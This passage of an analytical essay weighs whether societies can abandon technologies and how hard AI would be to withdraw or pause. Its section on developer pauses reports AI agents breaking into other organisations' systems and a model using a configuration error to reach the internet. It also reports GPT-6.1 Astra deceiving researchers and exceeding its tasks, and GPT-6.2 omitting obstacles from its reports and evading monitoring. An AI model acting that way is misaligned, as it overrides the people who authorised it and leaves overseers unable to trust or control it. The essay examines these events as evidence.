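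Simultaneous invention is also weak evidence that regulation can't stop a technology. If Alexander Graham Bell had never been born, Elisha Gray would probably have invented the telephone, but a law against telephones would have applied to Gray as well. Such cases show that one inventor can't prevent a technology by declining to work on it, but they leave open whether a government, or all governments together, could prevent it.

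Drago's *Technocalvinism* replies to the essay point by point. One of his counterexamples is the wheel, which people in Mesoamerica put on toys but not on carts, even though the Maya built long paved roads. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, since they were already carrying the goods themselves. The example is good evidence that people don't always use what they invent, but it is weaker evidence against Dafoe's theory, because none of the Aztecs' neighbours had carts either, and wheeled transport arrived soon after the Spanish did.

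Drago's more serious objection is that the essay's thesis can't be tested. Barnett and his co-founders limit their claim to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, so whenever a society gives something up, they can say the advantage wasn't large enough. They say this about human cloning, which they call an apparent counterexample, because its benefits would take decades or centuries to arrive. That explanation is plausible, but a fair test would require deciding which technologies count before knowing whether societies gave them up.

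The essay proposes nuclear weapons as the true test, because nothing else can replace them. Yet only nine countries have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s, and South Africa later dismantled the six bombs it had built. Many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally's, which are a kind of substitute. No state has given them up while facing a nuclear-armed enemy. Competition makes abolition very hard, but states have limited the spread of even this technology for decades.

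The essay's deeper problem is that it treats incentives as fixed. In the two-state game, adopting may stop being the best choice once the states can detect and punish cheating. Kulveit makes the related point that humanity coordinates badly now but could get better at it. Governments can also change incentives by paying for an alternative. Drago's example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised before it could compete with fossil fuels, much as Arthur's model implies they should.

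Dafoe is sympathetic to steering technology in this way but doubts that it is often feasible. It requires finding two paths that would both work, predicting where each leads, and choosing one that others aren't already taking. If Drago is right, there may also be a deadline. He argues that companies have more reason to build AI that assists workers while ordinary people still have money to spend on it, and that this market could shrink once AI has replaced enough workers.

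Predictions of inevitability can also serve the interests of those who make them. The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile* cites the head of the software company Evernote, who predicted that within three years he would always wear glasses that displayed information, like Google Glass. Google Glass failed with consumers, but companies have since sold millions of newer smart glasses, so a determinist could say that he was just early. It's hard to see what would disprove a prediction that a technology is inevitable if the prediction has no date.

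### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Historical cases are better evidence than either side's general arguments. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that people have delayed, abandoned or declined to build a surprising range of strategically promising technologies, including some that many people at the time thought were inevitable.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are among the clearest examples of a technology that societies have given up. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.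 The treaty has eliminated nearly all production of the chemicals it originally covered, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

*Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a report for the Canadian government, put the treaty's total cost through 2060 at 235 billion dollars and its benefits at about twice that, not counting lives saved. The treaty restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out less tempting, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the change. In terms of the game, these measures lowered the payoff for a lone adopter and raised it for those who abstained.

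Violations could also be detected, because the gases a hidden factory released could still be measured in the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

People kept their refrigerators throughout. Only the design changed, out of the three levels at which a technology can become fixed, and the companies that had made CFCs sold the replacements. DuPont, the largest producer, had cut back its research on replacements around 1980, when new American rules seemed unlikely, and took it up again when regulation looked more likely. Barnett and colleagues are right that a technology is easier to restrain when a good substitute exists, but regulation can also lead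 companies to develop one.

### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree, and by 1973 the United States had destroyed its stocks. American officials doubted that the weapons were useful on a battlefield, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Officials also worried that a cheap weapon of mass killing would help weak states more than strong ones. So the United States gave up little, and its decision has lasted more than fifty years.

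The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme, which grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

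The two-state game predicts the Soviet decision, since a treaty can't make cheating unprofitable when there is almost no chance of detecting it. It doesn't predict the American decision. The United States abstained alone for years, but its nuclear weapons kept its payoff well above 0. This is evidence that a powerful state can give up a weapon alone if it has another way to defend itself, but much weaker evidence that rivals will do the same.

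### Concorde and Germany's nuclear power

In 2003 British Airways and Air France retired Concorde, the only supersonic airliner still in service, after 27 years. An accident in 2000 had killed 113 people, demand was falling, and maintenance was getting more expensive. No airline has offered supersonic flights since, so crossing the Atlantic again takes seven or eight hours instead of about three and a half. Retiring Concorde gave competitors no advantage, because supersonic travel was not profitable enough for another airline to take over. The case shows that people will go back to a slower technology, but it does not show that they can give up one that would help their competitors.

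AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, associated with the researcher Katja Grace, excludes cases like this. It collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The United States' 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over land comes closer to fitting that description, since it protected people on the ground from noise even though it kept airlines from flying Concorde on many possible routes. The ban may not last, because in June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal it.

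Germany's decision to abandon nuclear power fits the definition better. After the accident at Fukushima in 2011, the government closed eight of the country's 17 reactors and set dates for closing the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimated that replacing the electricity lost in the first round of closures, mainly with coal power and imports, cost society 3 to 8 billion euros a year. Most of this cost came from deaths caused by air pollution.

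France and other neighbours kept their reactors, but competition did not force Germany to reopen its own. Germany is rich and could buy electricity from abroad, and losing some money is less serious than losing a war. A decision to abandon a technology can also become hard to reverse, whether or not it was wise. Germany's exit may last because a company that has dismantled a reactor would have to pay the full cost of building another, so sunk costs no longer favour keeping nuclear power.

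### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Dafoe examines the case of Japan most closely. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. Noel Perrin claimed in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that Japan then largely gave up this excellent military technology for more than two centuries, partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a highly trained swordsman. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, brought gunmaking under central control and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and samurai went back to the sword.

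Historians of Japan have criticised this account. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell shows that villagers owned many guns, which they used to protect crops from wild animals. Samurai also continued to study gunnery. Dafoe therefore overstates the case when he says in the interview that Japan lost the technology. Japan mostly stopped using guns in war and trying to improve them, which was easier because it had very little war between the 1630s and the 1850s. That peace may explain the neglect of guns better than any decision to reject them.

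The way Japan's isolation ended supports Dafoe even if Perrin was wrong about how the episode began. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships and demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan could not match the warships, and within five years its government had signed treaties that gave foreigners special privileges. After a revolution in 1868, Japan's new leaders set out to learn Western industry and warfare. Dafoe concludes that Japan had been free to choose only as long as the West refrained from coercing it. In terms of the game, the sea had kept Japan's payoff for abstaining alone from falling to 0 until steamships made the crossing easier.

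### Phones in schools and social media for children

Consumers, like states, can be caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American college students how much they would want to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average, students wanted $59 if other students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave, themselves included. Many were apparently using TikTok mainly because others did, so a rule that applied to everyone could have made them better off.

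Schools can impose such a rule. By the end of 2024, UNESCO had counted 79 education systems, about 40 percent of the world's, that restricted phones in schools by law or national policy. South Korea's national restrictions took effect in March 2026. Schools give up quite little, because pupils get their phones back at the end of the day.

The results of school phone bans so far are mixed. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025) studied a large school district in Florida and found that test scores improved in the second year of a phone ban and that pupils had fewer unexcused absences. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black pupils, and then began to fall. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English secondary schools and found that pupils' mental wellbeing was no different at schools with strict policies than at schools with permissive ones. Pupils at strict schools used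 their phones less during the school day, but not less overall. The English study compared schools at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that schools with worse problems had adopted stricter rules.

Australia has gone further. Since 10 December 2025, it has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars for platforms that don't. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The law is much easier to enforce because it puts the duty on a handful of companies instead of millions of families.

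But a count of closed accounts can't show how many children opened new ones with a false age or moved to an app the law doesn't cover, or whether those who left are happier. The law's first months are evidence that a government can make large companies withdraw a popular product from some of its users. They are weaker evidence that those users will stay away. The evidence about companies is still useful, because a few years earlier many people assumed that no government could control teenagers' use of social media.

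### What the successful cases share

The next table compares these cases on four features that might make a technology easier to give up.

| Case | Substitute | Visible harm | Few producers | Easy to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Other chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Little | Yes | No |
| Concorde | Slower aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German reactors | Coal, gas, wind, solar and imports | Mostly abroad | Yes | Yes |
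| Guns in Japanese warfare | Swords and bows | Little | Yes | Partly |
| Phones in schools | Lessons without them | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Social media for under-16s | Other apps | Disputed | Yes | Partly |

Only the first feature appears in every row, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. The substitutes were often poor, though. Swords are worse than guns, and a seven-hour flight is worse than a short one. Societies seem able to give up a technology if people can get by without it and no rival will ruin them for doing so.

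The number of producers matters because a government can supervise four power companies or ten platforms more easily than a million households. Schools can enforce phone bans on many students because each school controls its own building and teachers can see who is breaking the rule. Verification matters most when the parties don't trust each other. Germany closed its reactors for its own reasons, so nobody needed to check, whereas the lack of inspections badly weakened the ban on biological weapons.

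A list of successes can't show that these features caused them, because failures might share the same features. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, cite failures that are useful for comparison. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but people smuggled the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. In both cases the valuable part was information, which is easy to copy and hard to trace, and no alternative worked as well. The comparison supports the list of features, but Barnett and colleagues chose these examples to make a different point.

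Societies can also restrain a technology without abandoning it. An essay in The Guardian points out that biologists banned certain experiments with recombinant DNA in the 1970s and later allowed them under rules. Scientists gave up only some time and freedom, and they could study the risks before going ahead. AI companies have also paused some of their work for a few weeks or months. Barnett and colleagues accept that delay and regulation may be possible, so they disagree with their critics on this point less than their title suggests.

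Some of the features change as a technology spreads. When it is new, it usually has the fewest producers and people can still manage without it, but its harm is often invisible. CFCs had been in use for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland's warning. Governments still managed to phase them out because the industry was still concentrated and its customers cared more about keeping food cold than about which chemical they used to do it. Governments have far less time to act on a technology that millions of people can copy within a year of its release.

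### Why abandoned technologies are easy to overlook

People tend to remember the technologies they use and forget the ones they don't. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society, observes that we see only the results of past choices and wrongly assume there was no other way to reach the present. This leads us to underestimate how often societies give technologies up.

Suppose societies adopted 60 of 100 promising technologies and abandoned the other 40. If historians remember 90 percent of the adopted ones and 10 percent of the abandoned ones, they will know of 54 adoptions and 4 abandonments. It will look as though societies adopted 93 percent of promising technologies instead of 60 percent. The bias is probably worse for technologies that nobody built, since they leave no ruins or customers, and sometimes the only record of them is a few pages in an archive.

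Researchers who look for restraint can make the opposite mistake. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases and says many of them need much more investigation. Some may be technologies that didn't work or that nobody could afford. Even if all 160 were genuine, we couldn't work out how often restraint succeeds, because we don't know how many attempts failed.

A better method would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as a 1960 government forecast of the most important future technologies. Researchers could then record which ones societies adopted, which they gave up and which never worked, and check whether the abandoned ones had good substitutes and few producers. They would also need to judge how large an advantage each technology seemed to offer at the time. This would test the claim that Drago calls unfalsifiable, and researchers would be less tempted to assume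 in hindsight that anything people gave up must have been worth little.

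## How far AI is already hard to withdraw

AI is still spreading, so nobody can yet list which places kept it and which gave it up. But companies have withdrawn models and stopped training runs, and Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a month. These cases are some evidence that customers can replace one supplier's model fairly easily, and that most organisations could still manage without AI, with some difficulty. However, once a company has published a model's parameters, nobody can take them back.

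### Replacing one supplier

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single index of AI models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median one kept it for about seven weeks. No company has yet gained the kind of lead in model quality that, in Arthur's model, wins every later customer.

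The count somewhat overstates the competition. It covers models rather than companies, so it includes OpenAI's o1 replacing the company's own o1-mini. Some leads were also too small to mean much. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days in late 2025, until OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro beat it by 154.7 to 153.4, but the uncertainty range around each score is more than nine points wide.

Customers who could get a better model from another provider often stay with the one they have. In a survey for the investment firm Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*, only 11 percent of companies building on AI models had changed provider in the past year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider. (Menlo has invested in Anthropic.) This could mean that switching is expensive, or that it brings little benefit because a company that needs two months to switch would often finish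 after the new leader had been overtaken.

If switching models is expensive, it is probably mostly because of what a company builds around a model, such as its instructions, tests and connections to internal data. The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, suggests that value is moving from the companies that make models to those that build useful systems on a customer's own data. His evidence is that the top model's lead on Epoch AI's index fell from 26 to 6 percent. This is weak support, because the index has no natural zero and percentages of it therefore mean little. But if he is right, customers may become more dependent on whoever builds these systems even as the models become easier to replace.

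Forced switches are better evidence, because the customer can't choose to stay. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, had to its models, with less than five days' notice. Windsurf stayed in business by buying capacity elsewhere and encouraging its users to try Google's model. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Department of Defense and some others six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government in court, so the deadline shows only how long officials thought a switch would take.

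Changing the type of system would be harder. Nearly all the leading models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an approach to AI can win because it suits existing chips and software, even if another approach is better. Chip makers now design for transformers, so a rival that needs a different kind of arithmetic would start out slower and more expensive. This is the kind of feedback that Arthur described, but a new design that runs well on the same chips would avoid most of it. Nobody has shown that this feedback is preventing the adoption of a better design.

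### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's main model, from the menu the same day. Many users protested, some because they relied on GPT-4o for work and others because they had grown attached to its manner. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, explaining that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. It removed the model on 13 February.

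That percentage understates how many people wanted GPT-4o, because users of the free version could no longer choose it. Even 0.1 percent is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. But the second withdrawal lasted. By then, most users had spent six months with the newer models, and those who still wanted GPT-4o had two weeks' notice, compared with none the first time.

The first withdrawal was easy to reverse because OpenAI still had the model and the computers to run it. The users had neither, so all they could do was complain or leave. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists attachment among the social mechanisms that could change the course of AI's spread, and GPT-4o is a clear example. GPT-5 could also help with an essay, but it was no substitute for people who valued GPT-4o for itself. The episode is therefore evidence of attachment to one product, and almost no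 evidence about whether people could do without AI.

### Wide use and dependence

A technology can be widely used before anyone depends on it. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026. Companies have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they used AI in any function in the past two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026.

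Nearly four in five American businesses were still reporting no use of AI. But the survey gives small and large businesses equal weight, and most businesses are small, so the share of workers whose employers use AI is probably higher than the share of businesses that do. The survey also counts a single use in two weeks as a yes, which puts a shop owner who asked a chatbot to write one advertisement in the same category as a company that has replaced its customer service staff with AI.

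Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, helps separate the two. Drawing on earlier research, he argues that a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, people need access to it to take part, and replacing it would cause serious disruption. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements, but by its criteria the shop owner is only a user, while the company would be seriously disrupted if its AI stopped working.

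Software companies probably come closest to depending on AI. Google's management said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and in early 2026 that the share was about half. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put the share of its own code at more than 80 percent in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI, and they may count differently, so their shares are not closely comparable.

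Neither share measures how much these companies would lose without AI. Suppose a team completes 100 tasks a month with AI writing 80 percent of the code, and the same people could complete 70 without it. Removing the AI would then reduce the team's output by 30 percent, not 80 percent. If they had spent years reviewing code instead of writing it, they might complete only 40 tasks a month until they had regained their skills. They would also have to maintain a large amount of code that none of them wrote.

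Italy's temporary loss of ChatGPT was an early test of how hard AI is to withdraw. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They estimated that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. People in Italy also increased their use of tools for bypassing the block.

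A second paper by Kreitmeir and Raschky, covering more than 36,000 programmers, suggests the harm was smaller. Just after the ban, less experienced programmers produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, so few people had reorganised their work around it. So although the Italian case is good evidence that people had a fallback in 2023, it is weak evidence that they still have one.

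By early 2026 some programmers were unwilling to work without AI, even for a few hours. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was running an experiment that paid experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and some without it. In February 2026 it reported that between 30 and 50 percent of them were leaving tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. They presumably could have done this work by hand, as they had for years, so the lock-in came from their reluctance. The next generation of programmers could become unable to work without AI if they never learn how.

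What an organisation can still do without AI therefore depends on the staff and skills it has kept. A clinic that loses software for reading scans still has doctors who can read them, though perhaps a little less well than before they used it. A company that dismissed its translators has to find new ones, which may take weeks for Spanish and much longer for a rare language. The hardest case would be a service that grew because AI made it cheap. If a government office used AI to answer ten times as many letters as its staff ever could, people would come to expect replies, and bringing back the earlier staff would not be enough to write them.

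### What the spending on data centres will leave behind

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Most of this pays for data centres and their equipment, which the companies also use for purposes other than AI. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the power capacity of the largest AI data centre in operation, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly that of a large nuclear reactor.

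The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 McKinsey projection that demand for data-centre capacity will grow from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 in 2030, with AI accounting for about 70 percent of it.

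Sunk costs will keep much of this equipment running even if AI earns less than investors hoped. But chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than power plants. The large technology companies spread the cost of their servers over five or six years in their accounts, though some investors think two or three would be more realistic.

The next table shows how much equipment would remain if every company stopped buying chips. It assumes, for illustration, that companies buy once a year and that each chip works for exactly five years. The last column also assumes that investment had grown for five years at 77 percent a year, the rate planned for 2026.

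| Years after buying stops | Left if purchases had been steady | Left if purchases had grown by 77% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 60% | 87% |
| 3 | 40% | 72% |
| 4 | 20% | 46% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

Rapid growth lowers the average age of the stock of chips, so if companies stopped buying chips, the stock would shrink very little in the first two years. After five years, though, they would have to decide whether to replace it all. Herrera argues that finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes AI more capable, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more finance. If AI raises productivity less than investors expect, they can break this cycle by refusing to pay for the next set of chips. Investors in railways and power stations had far fewer such opportunities.

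The longest-lived assets built for AI are also the easiest to use for something else. A data-centre building can last for decades and could house ordinary computing. A gas plant may run for 40 years, and factories could use its electricity. Substations and transmission lines are similarly long-lived and reusable. AI chips are more specialised, although scientists could use many of them for simulations. So the spending may lock in gas-fired electricity more than it locks in AI. If AI companies stopped buying power, their suppliers would have good reason to sell it to others at any price that covered running costs.

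### Redesigning the world for machines

People can also become dependent on AI by rearranging their surroundings to suit it. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this "enveloping" in *The Fourth Revolution* (2014). In industrial robotics, an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher, for example, is a simple machine in a closed box, with hot water, detergent and racks that hold the plates in place, rather than a robot that washes dishes at the sink as a person does. The machine can do the job without being intelligent because people have removed everything it could not handle.

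Companies can envelop procedures as well as spaces. A company that wants software to approve its expenses may replace written explanations with a menu of twelve categories. Employees then learn to describe their purchases in terms the software accepts. Floridi worries that people will do most of the adapting because they are more flexible than machines. Changing the form back would take an afternoon, but the company can't easily return to the old procedure if it has dismissed the accountants who read the explanations.

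Recent AI models need fewer changes to their surroundings than the machines Floridi had in mind. They can read letters, use websites and follow instructions written for people, so a company can often introduce them without changing much else. This makes them easier both to adopt and to remove. A warehouse with robot-only areas has to be rebuilt before people can work there again, whereas an office where a model answers ordinary email can give the inbox back to a person. Programmers now write files of instructions for AI agents, but these take little work to produce and people can read them too.

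This advantage could disappear if organisations start redesigning their work around AI. Two companies whose models negotiate with each other might stop writing contracts that a lawyer could check in a reasonable time. A government that wants to be able to remove AI later could require that people remain able to carry out the most important procedures without it, and test this from time to time. This would be easiest before the redesign, while most procedures still suit people.

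### Why nobody can recall a published model

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own computers and train it further, for example to remove its safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the developer later regrets publishing the parameters, it can delete its own copy and ask websites to delete theirs, but it cannot find the others. In 2023 someone leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA about a week after the company had begun sharing them with selected researchers, and Meta could not get them back through takedown requests.

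Publication therefore meets the definition of practical irreversibility more clearly than anything else about AI. What people can do with the copies can still change. Running the largest models takes several expensive chips, so most users rely on companies that host them, and a government can regulate those companies. A published model also falls behind newer ones. But neither regulating hosts nor the arrival of newer models helps much against a small group that needs only one copy and already has suitable hardware.

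Open-weight models also limit how long governments can keep an ability from the public by restricting access to closed models. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If a developer kept a model private because it was too good at designing attacks on software, people might be able to download one of similar ability about four months later. Four months is long enough to repair many of the flaws the private model had found, but not to replace old equipment in hospitals or power stations.

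The real delay may be longer. Epoch AI also puts the average gap at 8 index points, which it compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, seven months after Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to reach that level. These scores are uncertain, and a general index doesn't measure how quickly open-weight models gain a particular dangerous skill. Four to eight months is a reasonable guess, but it is too rough to support plans that depend on an exact date.

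Governments could try to extend the delay by restricting open-weight models too. But many of the best ones come from Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which American law would not bind. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. If America restricted the development of more capable models and China did not, Chinese models could catch up within several months.

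A closed model is easier to withdraw than an open one only while its parameters stay secret. Anthropic has started training its sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If a thief published the parameters, Anthropic could not recall the model, just as if it had released them on purpose.

### How long developers have been willing to stop

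Developers themselves might stop before a capable model exists. Several paused some of their work in 2026, after a July test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems.

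In August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped all training of its most capable models.

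That pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape their restricted environments, and it then repaired the flaws they found. Training resumed on 1 October without internet access, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, and they had not verified the company's repairs.

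A company that can restart without outsiders noticing for three weeks could also do so in breach of an agreement with rivals to hold back. The pause was also narrow, since OpenAI kept selling its existing models and launched two new ones, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, around the same time.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. Cancelling it was much easier than withdrawing GPT-4o, because no customers relied on it yet. OpenAI still gave up a model it expected to be a major improvement, which is fairly good evidence that a developer will hold back a valuable product.

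OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said GPT-6.1 fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it described its work to users. GPT-6.2 did not clearly solve the second problem. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, states that the new model did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It was also better at evading monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 may still be safer than GPT-6.1, since the quoted comparison is with GPT-6. But cancelling GPT-6.1 seems to have delayed a more capable Astra by weeks without fully fixing GPT-6.1's faults.

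Anthropic's later delay looks more deliberate. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and said that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei acknowledged "costly delays". The company is using the time to move engineers to safety and security work. Smaller research projects are continuing, according to UA.News, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

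The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic went public, raising 81 billion dollars. Shareholders who expect growth give a company a new reason not to pause, so the decision is some evidence that a company can resist that pressure. But Anthropic already had their money, and a six-week delay is short. Its response if the safeguards are still not ready in January will be more informative.

Companies that pause could lose their leads. A six-week pause is slightly shorter than the median time a model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index. It is about a fifth of the average American lead over China and about a third of the smallest one. If every American company stopped making progress, Chinese developers working at their usual pace would catch up in about seven months on average. This estimate probably exaggerates the danger of a pause, because developers who are behind learn partly from the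 leaders' models and might slow down too.

Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows whether he is right, because no leading developer has yet stopped for long enough to lose its lead. The companies stopped for days or weeks, usually to fix a particular problem, and most of their rivals had similar problems.

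## Whether advanced AI could fix an arrangement indefinitely

Most kinds of lock-in eventually end. Power plants wear out, investors can refuse to pay for the next set of chips, and rulers who like things as they are grow old and die. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these limits. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that people could use it to build an institution that pursues almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They say much less about whether anyone would do this than about whether it is feasible.

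### The argument in three steps

The institution must first preserve a detailed statement of its goals. A written constitution can't cover cases its drafters never considered, but an AGI could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders. People could later run a stored copy and ask it what the founders would have wanted. If the institution kept copies all over the world, only a global disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

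Next, the institution must carry out those goals faithfully. Today's rulers depend on soldiers and officials who have their own aims and may refuse an order or join a coup. AI systems could do these jobs instead, but only if designers can make them reliably pursue the intended goals. Researchers call this the alignment problem, and nobody has solved it yet. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability, and the designers could use slow, expensive methods because a dominant institution could ban faster competitors.

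Finally, the institution must prevent anyone from overthrowing it. Here they assume it already has unrivalled military and economic power, and argue that it could keep this power by having AI watch everyone else. By their estimate, computing power roughly comparable to a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour to rent in 2022. At that price, one full-time AI watcher for each of today's 8.2 billion people would cost about 720 trillion dollars a year, roughly six times the world's economic output. But they report that the price of computation has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the cost to about 2.4 trillion dollars a year, roughly what the world now spends on its armed forces. They also think the institution could manage with much less surveillance, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or escaping into space.

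They consider the first and third steps solid but are less sure of the second, because they can't rule out every way an AI's goals might change. They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by halting all progress.

Finnveden and colleagues define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and much less uncertain afterwards. They mean uncertain to an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. By this definition, a society can be locked in while it is still changing, provided that it can reach only a few of the futures that were once possible. An outcome that was certain all along doesn't count, so lock-in applies only where things could have turned out differently, which the case for early governance also assumes. They admit that one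 drawback of the definition is that it doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from the settled view of thoughtful people who are still willing to change their minds.

### Why copies help, and when they don't

Suppose each copy of an AI answers a question wrongly 1 percent of the time, and that the copies err independently. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

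3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003, or 0.03 percent.

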